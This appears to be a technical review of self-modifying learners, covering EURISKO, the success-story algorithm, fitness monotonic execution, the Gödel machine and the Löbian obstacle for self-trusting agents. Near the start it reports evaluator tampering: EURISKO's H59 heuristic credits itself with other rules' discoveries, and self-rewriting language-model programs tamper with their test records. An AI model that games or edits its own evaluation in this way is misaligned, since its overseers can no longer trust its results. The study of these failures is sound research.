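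The same problem can arise in any system where the parts being evaluated can edit the evaluator or the records it uses. Language-model programs that rewrite their own code have since tampered with their test records in similar ways. Putting the evaluator out of reach prevents tampering but doesn't make the evaluator good. The fleets in *Traveller* could not alter the rulebook, yet EURISKO still found that 101 people could do better than the rules intended. Similarly, a heuristic could earn credit without tampering by proposing many trivial variations on one good conjecture. The tournament's organisers could close loopholes from one year to the next because they were outside the game, and only Lenat could do the same for EURISKO's protected code.

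Another of the program's heuristics was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. Unlike an evaluator that approves itself, this heuristic applied to itself, and EURISKO happened to delete it among the first, which ended the problem. If EURISKO had reached it last, it would already have deleted every other heuristic it had made.

### Why AM and EURISKO appeared to work

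In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown credited much of the programs' success to how they represented concepts. AM defined each mathematical concept by a short Lisp program. The definition of a set of sets, for example, checks that something is a set and that each of its elements is a set. If AM replaces "set" with "list" in both places, it gets the definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp is so close to mathematics that small, blind changes to short definitions often produced something meaningful. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and such changes seldom worked.

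EURISKO's ability to edit its own rules was of little use until Lenat wrote them in a form where an edit was likely to make sense. Each of his early heuristics consisted of two large blocks of code, one for its conditions and one for its actions, and changes to them almost always produced useless rules. He gradually divided the blocks among many specialised slots, and good heuristics began to appear once the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. EURISKO eventually helped with this work, defining about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

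Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, objected that nobody had tested this explanation. He noted that Lenat had first attributed AM's success to its heuristics, then to its representation, and finally blamed the limits of both programs on their lack of common knowledge about the world. Dietterich suspected that none of these mattered much. He thought AM's operations for creating concepts led to so many interesting ones that a brute-force search would also have found them with a tolerable amount of computation. As evidence, he cited work by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose operators had rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and other concepts in this way, without changing the internal form of the concepts they started from.

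Shen's result shows that a program can reach many of AM's concepts without AM's heuristics or changes to Lisp code. It does not show how AM reached them, and a person still had to choose the operators. The result has less bearing on EURISKO, where Lenat had a rough before-and-after comparison. Changes to heuristics mostly failed until he divided the heuristics into small pieces, but much else changed during those six years, so this was far from a controlled test. Under both explanations, much of the credit goes to choices that people made before the program ran.

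People made such choices during the work as well. EURISKO first designed microchips at the level of electric charges moving through semiconductors. The team changed this after James Gibbons, the project's human expert, decided that the level was too low. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who later designed self-modifying learners, also remarked on EURISKO's dependence on human help. Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that the automated super-mathematicians AM had led people to expect never appeared.

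For forty years nobody could check these accounts against the program, because Lenat did not release EURISKO's code and later said he had kept no copy. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, by White_Flame, describes how the files turned up in November 2023 in an archive of Stanford's old computer system, which had kept them behind a password until Lenat's death. Another programmer, seveno4, has published a version in a repository named *EURISKO* that runs on a revived form of Lenat's Lisp system, with almost no changes to the code. No study of what the code does seems to have been published yet. Such a study could establish how EURISKO calculated worth and perhaps what the protected code covered. It might not settle how much the program contributed to the *Traveller* fleets, because Lenat's morning decisions about which heuristics to keep were never part of the code.

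## The success-story algorithm: keeping only the self-changes that pay over a lifetime

EURISKO rated each of its rules separately, and the ratings relied on records that the rules could edit and on Lenat's own taste. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, describe a learner that relies on neither. It collects rewards from its environment and keeps a change to itself only while rewards have come in faster since the change than before it; otherwise, it undoes the change. They call this the *success-story algorithm* because the changes still in force always form a history of improvements.

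### A policy that changes itself

A learner's *policy* is whatever determines its next action. In most systems, a separate learning algorithm adjusts the policy. A *self-modifying policy* can itself choose actions that change it. One program then contains both the behaviour and the learning procedure, so changing it can affect either.

In the version called incremental self-improvement, the policy is a table of probabilities. For each numbered cell of the program, the table gives the probability of each of a few simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or jumping back to the first cell. To act, the learner draws an instruction according to the current cell's probabilities, carries it out and moves on. All instructions are equally likely at first, so the learner starts out behaving randomly.

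Only one instruction, IncProb, can change the policy. It raises a chosen probability in the table and lowers the others in the same cell to compensate. IncProb has its own probabilities in the table, so the learner can use it to make IncProb itself more frequent or to direct it at different cells. Such a change doesn't immediately affect how the learner handles its task, but it alters how the learner will change itself later. No probability can fall below 0.001, so the learner never entirely stops trying new things.

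Before arriving at this design, Schmidhuber proposed a potentially infinite hierarchy of programs in 1987, with each level improving the programs on the level below. In *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1994), he explains that the separate levels seemed unnatural and that he wanted to collapse them into one. With a single level, nobody has to decide what improves the top level, but the learner still needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones.

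### Checkpoints and backtracking

The learner has one life, which starts at time 0, and its clock keeps running even when a task restarts. It stores its history on a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. Before changing any probabilities, it saves their current values on the stack so that it can restore them later. It also adds *checkpoints*, each of which records the time and the total reward so far.

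An evaluation has four steps:

1. If the stack has no checkpoint, add one and stop.
2. Otherwise, work out the reward per unit of time since the latest checkpoint, and since the one before it (or since birth, if there is no other).
3. If the rate since the latest checkpoint is strictly higher, add a new checkpoint and stop.
4. If it is not, restore the policy to what it was at the latest checkpoint, remove that checkpoint and return to step 1.

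Let R(*t*) be the total reward up to the present time *t*, and let *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₖ be the surviving checkpoints from before this evaluation, oldest first. When the evaluation ends, they satisfy the *success-story criterion*:

R(*t*)/*t* < (R(*t*) − R(*t*₁))/(*t* − *t*₁) < (R(*t*) − R(*t*₂))/(*t* − *t*₂) < … < (R(*t*) − R(*t*ₖ))/(*t* − *t*ₖ)

The reward rate since each surviving checkpoint must therefore be higher than the rate since the one before it, starting from birth.

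Suppose the learner has earned 40 units of reward by time 100. It made one change at time 40, when its total was 10, and another at time 80, when its total was 32, with a checkpoint just before each change.

| Measured since | Reward | Time | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 40 | 100 | 0.40 |
| First change | 30 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Second change | 8 | 20 | 0.40 |

The rate since the second change is lower than the rate since the first, so the algorithm undoes the second change. It then compares the rate since the first change (0.50) with the rate since birth (0.40), and keeps the first change because the rate since it is higher.

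### How early changes earn credit

The reward rate since a change counts all later reward, including reward that results from later changes. Suppose instead that the first change had no direct effect on reward, but made the learner more likely to find a useful second change. The learner earns 0.25 per unit of time both before and after the first change, so its total at time 80 is 20. The second change raises the rate to 1, and the total again reaches 40 at time 100. The rate since the first change is still 30/60, or 0.50, so that change survives even though all of the extra reward came after the second.

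The calculation is the same whether a change affects behaviour or the learning procedure. A better learning procedure leads to better changes, which bring in more reward and so raise the reward rate measured from the time the procedure changed. Schmidhuber and colleagues therefore do not need a second evaluator to judge the learning, or a third to judge the second. The reward signal, the stack and the rule for comparing rates are fixed, which stops the regress. No instruction in this system can write a false checkpoint, whereas EURISKO's H59 could add its name to other rules' discoveries.

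This makes the system a reflective learner, though a very simple one. It assesses a change only by comparing two numbers and never determines why the change worked, whereas Autognostic looked for the step that caused a failure.

An early change also has to survive until its benefits arrive. In the second version of the example, the rate at time 80 was 0.25 both since the first change and since birth, so an evaluation then would have undone the change. The policy can therefore influence when evaluations happen. The first IncProb after an evaluation begins a sequence of changes, and an instruction called EndSelfMod ends it and sets how many more non-zero rewards must arrive before the next evaluation. The learner can also use this to test two changes together if each would be harmful without the other.

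### Finding the way through mazes

Schmidhuber and colleagues first tested a simpler learner on mazes where many places look the same to the agent, because it can detect only whether the way ahead is blocked and whether the squares to its left and right are free. Its programs consist of instructions such as "walk forward until the left side is free, then turn left", plus a jump instruction that repeats earlier ones.

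The agent found its programs by Levin search, a method from the 1970s that gives each candidate program running time in proportion to its probability and keeps doubling the time limit until one succeeds. The first maze had 952 free squares, and its shortest route was 127 steps long. Levin search found this route after about 97 million steps. It was compared with Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. Two versions of Q-learning with limited information failed to solve the maze within a billion steps, as did a random search. A version that knew its exact position needed about 695,000 steps. This experiment tested Levin search without the success-story algorithm.

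The second maze had seven goals at increasing distances from the start. The agent spent ten rounds finding goals 1 to 4, then ten finding goals 1 to 5, and so on up to all seven. An adaptive form of Levin search raised the probabilities of the instructions in each successful program. Schmidhuber and colleagues ran this search with and without the success-story algorithm, and with and without resetting the probabilities whenever they added a goal. The table shows how many thousands of steps the agent needed in the first round with each set of goals.

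| Method | Goals 1–4 | Goals 1–5 | Goals 1–6 | Goals 1–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search | 8.7 | 1,024 | 10,530 | 27,820 |
| Adaptive, with resets | 12.9 | 382 | 553 | 650 |
| Adaptive with success-story algorithm, with resets | 12.2 | 237 | 331 | 405 |
| Adaptive, no resets | 13.0 | 487 | 192 | 289 |
| Adaptive with success-story algorithm, no resets | 11.5 | 345 | 85 | 230 |

Most of the improvement on the harder sets came from adaptation. With all seven goals and no resets, adaptation reduced the search from 27.8 million steps to 289,000, and the success-story algorithm reduced it to 230,000. Over all forty rounds, the algorithm more than halved the total, from 1.82 million steps to 873,000. It also made the agent less sensitive to the learning rate, which determines how much each success changes the probabilities. With the algorithm, the agent found every goal within 100 million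 steps at every learning rate tested, from 0.01 to 0.95. Without the algorithm or resets, only low rates worked for many of the goals.

Undoing changes helped with goal 6. The shortest program for goal 5 ended with an instruction to walk until blocked and turn right, while the best one for goal 6 had a jump in that position. Repeated success with goal 5 had made the jump unlikely. As time passed without enough new reward, the success-story algorithm undid some of the adjustments, which made the jump more likely again and shortened the search. At the end of the experiment, only 63 adjustments were still in force without resets, compared with 996 for the adaptive search that never undid any.

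These results support undoing changes that no longer improve the agent's reward, although Schmidhuber and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between runs. The results provide little evidence about learning to learn, because the agent could not change the rule that adjusted its probabilities or influence when evaluations happened.

### Learners that control their own changes

In a third experiment, the learner used the full system with IncProb. It had to compute a series of functions that began with x + y and ended with (x + y − z)⁸, and earned a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Harder functions became more frequent as it improved. After about 100 million trials, it could compute the last function almost perfectly. A random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials, or a billion times as many.

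The comparison exaggerates the value of self-modification because the random search had to solve the hardest function directly, while the learner could work up to it through easier ones. A fixed learning rule given the same series of functions would have been a fairer comparison. Still, the learner's use of IncProb changed sensibly, becoming much more frequent early on and much less frequent towards the end, when little remained to learn. Only about 200 of the roughly 500,000 changes the learner made during its life were still in force at the end.

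An earlier version of the system had to cross a small grid from a fixed start to a goal. Schmidhuber reports that a trip took 12,637 time steps on average when IncProb and the corresponding instruction for lowering probabilities had no effect. When both instructions worked, the average fell to about 80 by the end of a billion-step life. The improvement came in bursts. After more than 5 million steps without a new record, the shortest trip fell from 83 steps to 32 within about 2.4 million steps. Schmidhuber suggests that the learner had made a discovery that allowed further improvements. The discovery may have been a better way for the learner to change itself, or a better route that was easy to shorten.

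In a larger test, two learners shared a world of 600 by 500 pixels. One had to find a key and open a door for the other, which then had to find a second key and open the way to the goal. At first they reached the goal about once every 300,000 instruction cycles. Over 130,000 trials, the average trial became 60 times shorter. Several versions of Q-learning failed to solve the same task.

The learners kept some changes to their own learning procedure. In another of Schmidhuber's tasks, the learner had to write the right number into each of thirty variables. At one point, at least 13 of the 167 changes in force altered the probability of IncProb or EndSelfMod, which are instructions that control self-modification. But none of these experiments measures how much such changes helped. One could test this by running a version that can change every probability except those of the instructions that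 control self-modification. If that version did just as well, the changes to the learning procedure would not have helped.

### Lucky and unlucky periods

The success-story algorithm evaluates each change on a single stretch of experience, so luck can make its evaluation wrong. In the example with changes at times 40 and 80, suppose the learner has a 55% chance of earning 1 unit of reward at each time step after the first change, and the second change has no effect. The learner earned 22 units between the two changes, exactly the expected amount. At time 100, the algorithm will keep the second change if the learner earned at least 12 units in the last 20 steps, which will happen about 41% of the time.

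Schmidhuber accepts that the learner can never prove that a change caused an improvement. He argues that mistakes need not be disastrous, because a harmful change usually survives only when later, better ones outweigh it, and because the learner can always reverse it with another change. In *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (2011), he adds that the learner learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable. However, the algorithm does not calculate how reliable a rate is, and can favour longer evaluations only if they happen to lead to faster reward. In the function experiment, the designers also fixed the wait at five non-zero rewards, so the learner could not have learned to extend it.

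Waiting longer also corrects only errors in the rate measured since the latest change. The rate since the first change is a weighted average of the rate between the two changes and the rate since the second, so the second change passes exactly when the rate since it is higher than the rate between the changes. Waiting cannot alter that earlier rate. If the learner was unlucky and earned only 18 units between times 40 and 80, the second change has to beat 0.45 instead of 0.55. A useless change, or even one that lowers the learner's true rate to 0.50, will then probably survive however long the learner waits. As Schmidhuber points out, a later change could repair the damage, but the learner would first have to find that change.

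The success-story algorithm can also keep a bad change because a good one outweighs it. Bossens, Townsend and Sobey (2019), in *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception*, built self-modifying learners that could add parts to a neural network. They suspected that the algorithm missed small harms from the added parts because it judged them together with other, very helpful changes. They also found a surge of surviving changes at the end of each run, when the algorithm had not had time to remove the bad ones. A count of surviving changes therefore overstates how many are useful.

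### When the task changes

The algorithm cannot distinguish a bad change from a task that has become harder. Suppose all reward stops at time 100 in the original example, after the first change has survived. At a later time *t*, the reward rate since that change is 30/(*t* − 40), and the rate since birth is 40/*t*. The two are equal at time 160, so an evaluation then would undo the change even if it did not cause the loss of reward.

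Schmidhuber replies that the learner has no other way to respond unless it knows more about its environment. He expects it to undo changes, starting with the newest, until those that remain are useful for both the old task and the new one. But the stack orders changes by when the learner made them, not by which task they suit. If a change that is useful only for the old task lies beneath ten that are useful for both, the algorithm must undo all ten before it can reach the one that causes trouble. The learner could instead try to counteract the troublesome change with a new one, but it would have to find a suitable change by trial and error.

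Differences in reward between tasks cause a related problem. If a task that yields 1 unit of reward per time step is followed by one that yields at most 0.2, the learner's reward rate falls even if it does the second task perfectly. The algorithm may then undo changes that the learner will need when the first task returns. Bossens (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with limited prior knowledge in long-term environments*, found that correcting for differences between the tasks' reward functions helped learners avoid forgetting when their performance was evaluated with a long-term measure.

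Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm makes little sense in an environment where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does, because the only way to satisfy the criterion is then to keep no changes. Competition does not always create such an environment. In one experiment, three learners chased each other, gaining a point for each catch and losing one for being caught. Each learner's task became harder as the others improved, but all three kept adding successful changes because they lost points more slowly over time.

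### Choosing when to be judged

A policy can delay its evaluation, but Schmidhuber argues that waiting uses up time, which lowers the reward rate if nothing useful happens. EndSelfMod also never becomes impossible, so an unfinished sequence of changes eventually ends. In the 1997 system, however, the evaluation then has to wait for further rewards, so a change that stopped almost all reward would delay its own removal, possibly for a long time.

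A useless change can also survive because it was well timed, even though time spent waiting for reward counts against it. Suppose that a learner receives 10 units of reward every 20 steps, whatever it does, and makes a useless change at time 39. By time 60, it has received 20 units in the 21 steps since the change, a rate of about 0.95, compared with 0.50 since birth. The change will pass every later evaluation too, because the learner received only one reward in its first 39 steps and one every 20 steps after that. Changes made just before a reward therefore tend to survive, even if the learner doesn't understand the reward schedule. The effect is smaller when the period before the change is long, since one reward more or less then makes little difference to the rate.

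### The cost of learning from one life

Learning this way is also slow, because the learner has to find useful changes by trial and error and evaluating each one takes time. Bossens and colleagues compared a plain self-modifying learner with a deep-learning system called DRQN on twenty mazes, using a 13-by-13 grid. DRQN combines Q-learning with a neural network that has memory. The learners could see only whether the four neighbouring squares were free, and received a reward only at the goal.

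On the ten easy mazes, DRQN eventually earned reward at about 70% of the best possible rate, and the self-modifying learner at just over 30%. On the ten difficult mazes, DRQN reached about 40%, while the self-modifying learner reached only 2 to 2.5%, even after 80 million steps. The plain learner usually picked up only the general direction of the goal.

This comparison counted the learners' actions but not their computing time, which the success-story algorithm was designed to take into account. On the difficult mazes, a run of DRQN took 40 to 50 days, while most runs of the self-modifying learners that did not use DRQN took 20 to 60 hours. If reward were measured per hour of computing, the plain learner would lose most or all of its disadvantage.

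Bossens and colleagues also let a self-modifying learner decide when to follow DRQN's recommended actions and when to train the network. This learner reached 40 to 50% of the best rate on the difficult mazes. It relied less on the network where the recommended actions were poor, which helped it leave dead ends where DRQN alone got stuck. It did far better than the plain learner, but its advantage over DRQN in average reward was not statistically significant. The learner could choose when to use a good learning method much more easily than it could build one from simple instructions.

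### Running better versions more often

The success-story algorithm follows a single history, so it explores slowly and is hard to run in parallel. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, instead keep many versions of a learner. Each version is a neural network that can change all of its own weights (the numbers that determine how it responds to an input), and no separate learning algorithm adjusts them.

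A network has far more weights than outputs, so it cannot output a new value for each weight. Kirsch and Schmidhuber solve this by having the network output lists of numbers and multiply them together. For example, a layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs has 1,024 weights. If the network produces two lists of 32 numbers and multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, it gets 1,024 products, one for each weight. It then uses these products to update the weights, including those that will produce the next update.

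*Fitness monotonic execution*, their method for choosing between versions, starts with a randomly initialised network. It then repeatedly picks a stored version, with better performers more likely to be picked, runs it for 1,000 steps while the network changes itself, and stores the result as a new version. A bad change does not have to be undone, because the earlier version is still stored and will probably run more often.

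The method's first test was a two-armed bandit, a choice between two levers, one of which always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, the method found a version that always chose the rewarded lever. Hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result, did equally well, so this test showed no advantage for self-modification.

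The advantage appeared in Cartpole, where the learner moves a cart to balance a pole. The self-modifying networks improved faster than hill climbing and eventually balanced the pole for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber take this as a sign that the method selects good ways of self-modifying as well as good policies. But the networks' changes may have been better than random noise from the start, because they depended on the network's inputs and actions. One could test which explanation is right by giving an early and a late version equally good policies and comparing how fast they improve from there.

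In another test, the rewarded lever changed at random intervals. Networks that received the reward as an input learned to switch levers, while those that did not failed to adapt. The successful networks were therefore learning from reward within a run, although no one had programmed a rule for doing so.

Unlike the success-story algorithm, fitness monotonic execution does not assume that the learner has only one life. It needs to run many versions separately, which is easy in a simulation but not for a single robot that cannot return to an earlier state of the world. The success-story algorithm credits a change with all the reward that follows, whereas fitness monotonic execution ranks each version by its own average reward. A version that performs poorly but is good at improving itself will therefore seldom run, unless one of its early descendants does well enough to be selected.

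Kirsch and Schmidhuber describe their experiments as minimal and leave open whether the method is itself a simple meta-optimiser, the kind of human-designed procedure they wanted to eliminate. The method determines which changes get more running time, but not how the networks change. It is therefore the evaluator, and the networks cannot alter it.

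## The Gödel machine: changing oneself only on proof

The success-story algorithm can judge a change only after the learner has tried it. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a learner that judges changes in advance. It may rewrite any part of its program, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected reward. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine, so the case for it is purely mathematical.

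### The initial program and its axioms

A Gödel machine starts with a program whose two parts run side by side. One part earns reward from the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the *proof searcher*, looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it would be worthwhile.

The machine measures worth by a utility function, usually the reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

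u = E[r(*t*) + r(*t* + 1) + … + r(*T*)]

Here *t* is the present time, *T* is the end of the machine's life, r is the reward at each step, and E is the expected value given the current state of the machine and its environment. The designer could choose another function, such as the worst-case reward.

The machine's proofs start from axioms, which are statements it uses without proving them. The designer must supply enough axioms for the machine to deduce what a program would do and how much reward it would bring.

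| Axioms about | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The counter that marks the current instruction goes up by 1 at each step, unless there is a jump |
| Rewards and costs | Total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input reads 11 |
| Environment | The environment follows one of a given set of probability distributions |
| Initial state | Digits 7 to 9 of the memory start as 010 |
| Utility | The formula for u |

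The machine also has the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability. Its initial state includes its own program. A program can contain a routine that prints the whole program, so this does not require an endless series of copies inside copies.

The searcher runs small programs that write proofs line by line. These programs can add an axiom, combine earlier lines by a rule of inference, delete a line, or record the contents of part of the memory as an observed fact. They cannot write anything else into a proof. EURISKO's H59 raised its own rating by adding its name to a record, but a program inside a Gödel machine cannot add the line "this rewrite is useful" without proving it.

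The searcher uses a version of Levin search to divide time among these small programs. Each program has a probability P, and in phase *i* it runs for up to 2^*i* × P steps. Suppose a program with a probability of 1/8 needs 100 steps to write the right proof. It gets 128 steps in the tenth phase, and by the end of that phase the whole search has used at most about 2,000 steps. If the program's probability is one in a million, the search may take about 268 million steps. Schmidhuber calls the method optimal in the limited sense that this delay is a constant factor, which does not grow with the difficulty of the proof. The constant can be enormous, and he relies on the machine to reduce it by rewriting the searcher.

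### From proof to switch

For each candidate program, the searcher looks for a proof of a *target theorem*:

u(state at *t*₁ with the switch on) > u(state at *t*₁ with the switch off)

The switch is a single bit in memory. If it is on at time *t*₁, the candidate takes over; otherwise, the present program keeps running and searching. The candidate therefore has to beat everything the machine would otherwise do, including any rewrite it would make later.

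Suppose the machine has 1,000 minutes left and earns 1 unit of reward per minute. Installing a program takes 10 minutes, during which the machine can keep searching but earns nothing. Programs X and Y would each earn 3 units per minute, but X deletes the proof searcher and Y keeps it. The searcher, as long as it exists, will eventually find a third program that earns 4 units per minute. The table shows the total reward from each choice.

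| Choice | Third program found after 100 minutes | Third program found after 400 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep searching | 3,660 | 2,760 |
| Switch to X | 2,970 | 2,970 |
| Switch to Y | 3,830 | 3,530 |

If the third program is 100 minutes away, the machine will not switch to X, although X would triple its rate of reward. It will switch to Y if it can prove that switching is worth more than continuing to search. If the third program is 400 minutes away, even switching to X is better than waiting. But if the searcher would find Y in five minutes, continuing to search would be worth 3,520, and the target theorem for X would again be false.

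Once the searcher has completed a proof for Y, a routine called *check* confirms that the last line has the form of a target theorem. The theorem is about a moment *t*₁ slightly in the future, because checking takes time. If too little time is left before *t*₁, the routine stops and the machine needs another proof. Otherwise it turns on the switch, waits until *t*₁ has passed and transfers control to the new program. Nothing else in the initial program can turn on the switch or start a candidate. The new program can then overwrite all the software, including *check* itself, the axioms and the utility function, but not parts that belong to the hardware, such as the clock.

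### The optimality theorem and the meta levels

Schmidhuber's main result is the *global optimality theorem*. It assumes that the designer can express the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent. Under these assumptions, whenever the machine switches because it has proved a target theorem, starting the new program at that moment has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one. The proof is short because the target theorem already states this.

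"Globally optimal" therefore describes the choice between switching now and continuing to search. Y need not be the best possible program. Another program might earn 50 units per minute, but if its advantage does not follow from the axioms, the machine will never adopt it on the basis of a proof. The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever find anything it can prove useful.

Consistency is also too weak an assumption, because the agent's proofs are reliable only if its axioms are true. Schmidhuber imagines an agent at 8 pm with an empty fridge and shops that close at 8.30. It can prove that it should leave at once and work out the details of the route later. If its axioms wrongly gave the closing time as 9.00, they would still be consistent, but the agent might prove that it could safely leave at 8.45.

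A false axiom can do further damage when the agent finds the shop shut. This observation contradicts its axioms, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, including a target theorem for every candidate program. Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these contradictions, because an event can be unlikely under the axioms without contradicting them. But if the probabilities are wrong, the machine can still prove that a bad rewrite is useful.

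He presents the treatment of meta levels as one of the main points of the design. A proof about Y must cover everything Y would go on to do, including the rewrites Y makes and the rewrites those lead to, so one proof covers every level. In the table, the values of keeping the searcher and of earning 3 units per minute are part of the same total, so the machine needs no separate measure of how well it improves itself.

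Unlike the success-story algorithm, which evaluates changes by the reward already received, the Gödel machine evaluates them by the reward it can prove it should expect. The regress of evaluation stops at its axioms. The machine can replace these axioms, and even its utility function, but it must first prove from the old axioms that the replacements serve the old utility function better. All of its software can therefore change, but if an axiom is false, the machine still uses it when deciding whether to remove it.

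### Proofs and tests

Schmidhuber considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory than the success-story algorithm, which does not necessarily favour the best changes. He sees a similar drawback in EURISKO. Testing is also slow. To measure a policy's lifetime reward, the learner has to follow that policy for its whole life, so it can test only one. A proof might settle the question in minutes, and checking a finished proof is quick.

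Tests need fewer assumptions, however. The success-story algorithm undoes changes when reward falls, even if nobody foresaw the cause. A Gödel machine can use observations too, but only to draw conclusions that its axioms allow. It could also start with a learner that uses the success-story algorithm to earn reward while the searcher looks for proofs.

Marcus Hutter had already designed general problem solvers that search for programs with provable properties, but they cannot change the way they search. Schmidhuber estimates that their constant slowdown factors typically far exceed 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Gödel machine could in principle remove such a slowdown by proving that a faster searcher was worth installing. But to do so, it has to establish that its future proofs will lead to good decisions, which Martin Löb's 1955 theorem makes difficult.

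### Why an agent cannot simply trust its own proofs

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it has proved, in some theory T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. Let φ be the statement that a certain action is safe, and let □φ mean "there is a proof of φ in T". The agent knows that its successor will take the action only if □φ is true. To conclude that the action is safe, the agent also needs □φ → φ, or "if T proves φ, then φ is true". This step seems harmless because the agent already relies on T for its own decisions.

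Löb's theorem applies to any consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Writing ⊢ for "proves", it is:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T can already prove φ. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no such theory can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ but not φ. Then adding "φ is false" to T gives a consistent theory. This new theory proves that T has no proof of φ, since otherwise φ would be true. If T has no proof of φ, adding "φ is false" to T cannot cause a contradiction, so the new theory has proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

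The agent can therefore establish □φ → φ only for actions that T proves safe without relying on trust. Suppose it has had time to prove 40 actions safe, and its successor is fast enough to prove 400 safe. The agent can establish □φ → φ for the 40, but it has to find the proof itself for each of the others. It cannot avoid this by adding □φ → φ to T as an axiom for all φ, because the axiom would also cover 0 = 1, which T would then prove by Löb's theorem.

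Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, named this the *Löbian obstacle*. They wanted agents that would approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the design would repeat across generations like a pattern of tiles. If everything T proves is true, the successor is as safe as the agent. A person who believes in T can see this, but the agent cannot prove it in T.

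### Trust that runs down

A stronger theory can justify trust in a weaker one. Given a theory T₀, the theory T₁ adds the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ is true" for every sentence φ. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and T₃ extends T₂. An agent that reasons in T₃ can then approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₂.

| Agent | Theory it reasons in | Strongest successor it can approve on trust |
|---|---|---|
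| Original | T₃ | One that reasons in T₂ |
| First successor | T₂ | One that reasons in T₁ |
| Second successor | T₁ | One that reasons in T₀ |
| Third successor | T₀ | None of these |

The third successor cannot build another agent that acts on proofs in T₀ unless it checks that agent's actions in advance. Starting with T₁₀₀ would allow a hundred generations, but the hundredth would be in the same position. A designer could combine T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on into one theory, but the first agent would then have to choose a particular level for its successor, such as T₅₀₀, and the levels would fall from there. Each generation's theory also proves less than its parent's, although each generation is supposed to be more capable than the last.

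### Repairs and what they cost

Logicians can construct an endless sequence of theories in which each one proves that the next is reliable, so every agent in a line of successors can trust the one after it. This leads to a new problem, the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent has to make sure that somebody presses a button, but there is no deadline. It considers leaving the job to its successor, whose proofs it trusts. The successor will press the button unless it proves that the button will be pressed anyway, so the agent concludes that the button will be pressed either way and does nothing. Its successor reasons the same way about the next agent, and nobody ever presses the button.

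Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied a formal model in which the agent is part of its environment and its future versions are ordinary objects in it. They showed that naive approaches either let the agent put off an important task forever or prevent it from justifying even obviously safe rewrites. The second problem is the Löbian obstacle.

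A more careful repair, known as parametric polymorphism, weakens what the agent claims. The agent tries to prove only that an action is safe for the next κ steps, where κ is an unspecified whole number, rather than safe forever. It also trusts the theory in a weaker way. If the theory proves something about κ, the agent may conclude that it is true of κ − 1, provided κ is at least 1. This avoids the problem posed by Löb's theorem because the agent concludes slightly less than the theory proved.

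Suppose κ is 5. The agent checks that its own next step is safe, then hands over to a successor that acts only on a proof of safety for 5 steps. The agent discounts that proof to 4 steps, which together with its own step gives the 5 it needs. The successor can use the same theory and the same argument, so the guarantee does not shrink with each handover. The argument works for every finite κ, so an outsider can conclude that nothing will ever go wrong, although the agent cannot prove this. However, the repair suits only goals of avoiding something. An agent that fails to keep a room free of fire fails at a definite step, but if it fails to press a button "eventually", there is no step at which it has failed, so a guarantee for κ steps does not help.

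The simplest repair is for the agent to verify each of its successor's actions. This is safe, but it limits the successor to actions the original agent has already thought through. Other researchers have dropped the requirement of proof and let the agent trust its successor with some probability.

### Whether the obstacle defeats the Gödel machine

The global optimality theorem concerns only rewrites that the machine has proved useful, so Löb's theorem does not refute it. But Löb's theorem may greatly reduce the number of such rewrites, depending on whether the proofs require the machine to trust its own later proofs.

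If the third program is 100 minutes away and the searcher would adopt it with or without Y, the two futures are the same from minute 110 onwards. Until then the machine earns 270 units with Y and 100 without it, so switching gains 170 units whether the third program is good or bad. To justify the switch, the machine has to predict that it will make the same later rewrite in both futures, but it does not have to prove that the rewrite is an improvement.

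Suppose a program Z doubles the speed of the searcher, so that it finds its next rewrite after 50 minutes instead of 100. Finding a rewrite sooner is useful only if the rewrite is good. If the machine has not yet identified which program it will find, its main evidence that the program will be good is that the searcher will have proved it better. The machine must then infer that the program will be better from the fact that the searcher will have proved it so, and Löb's theorem blocks this inference. Schmidhuber gives doubling the speed of part of the searcher as an example of a change that may be easy to prove worthwhile. The proof might be easy if the saved time went directly to earning reward, but it is much harder than he suggests if the benefit comes from later rewrites.

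The obstacle therefore matters most for the changes that would make the machine a reflective learner. The machine has trouble proving that it should change how it searches for improvements, although it can still prove that it should change how it does its task. Justifying a switch to a program like X, which deletes the searcher, doesn't require trusting later proofs, so ending self-improvement could be easier to justify than speeding it up.

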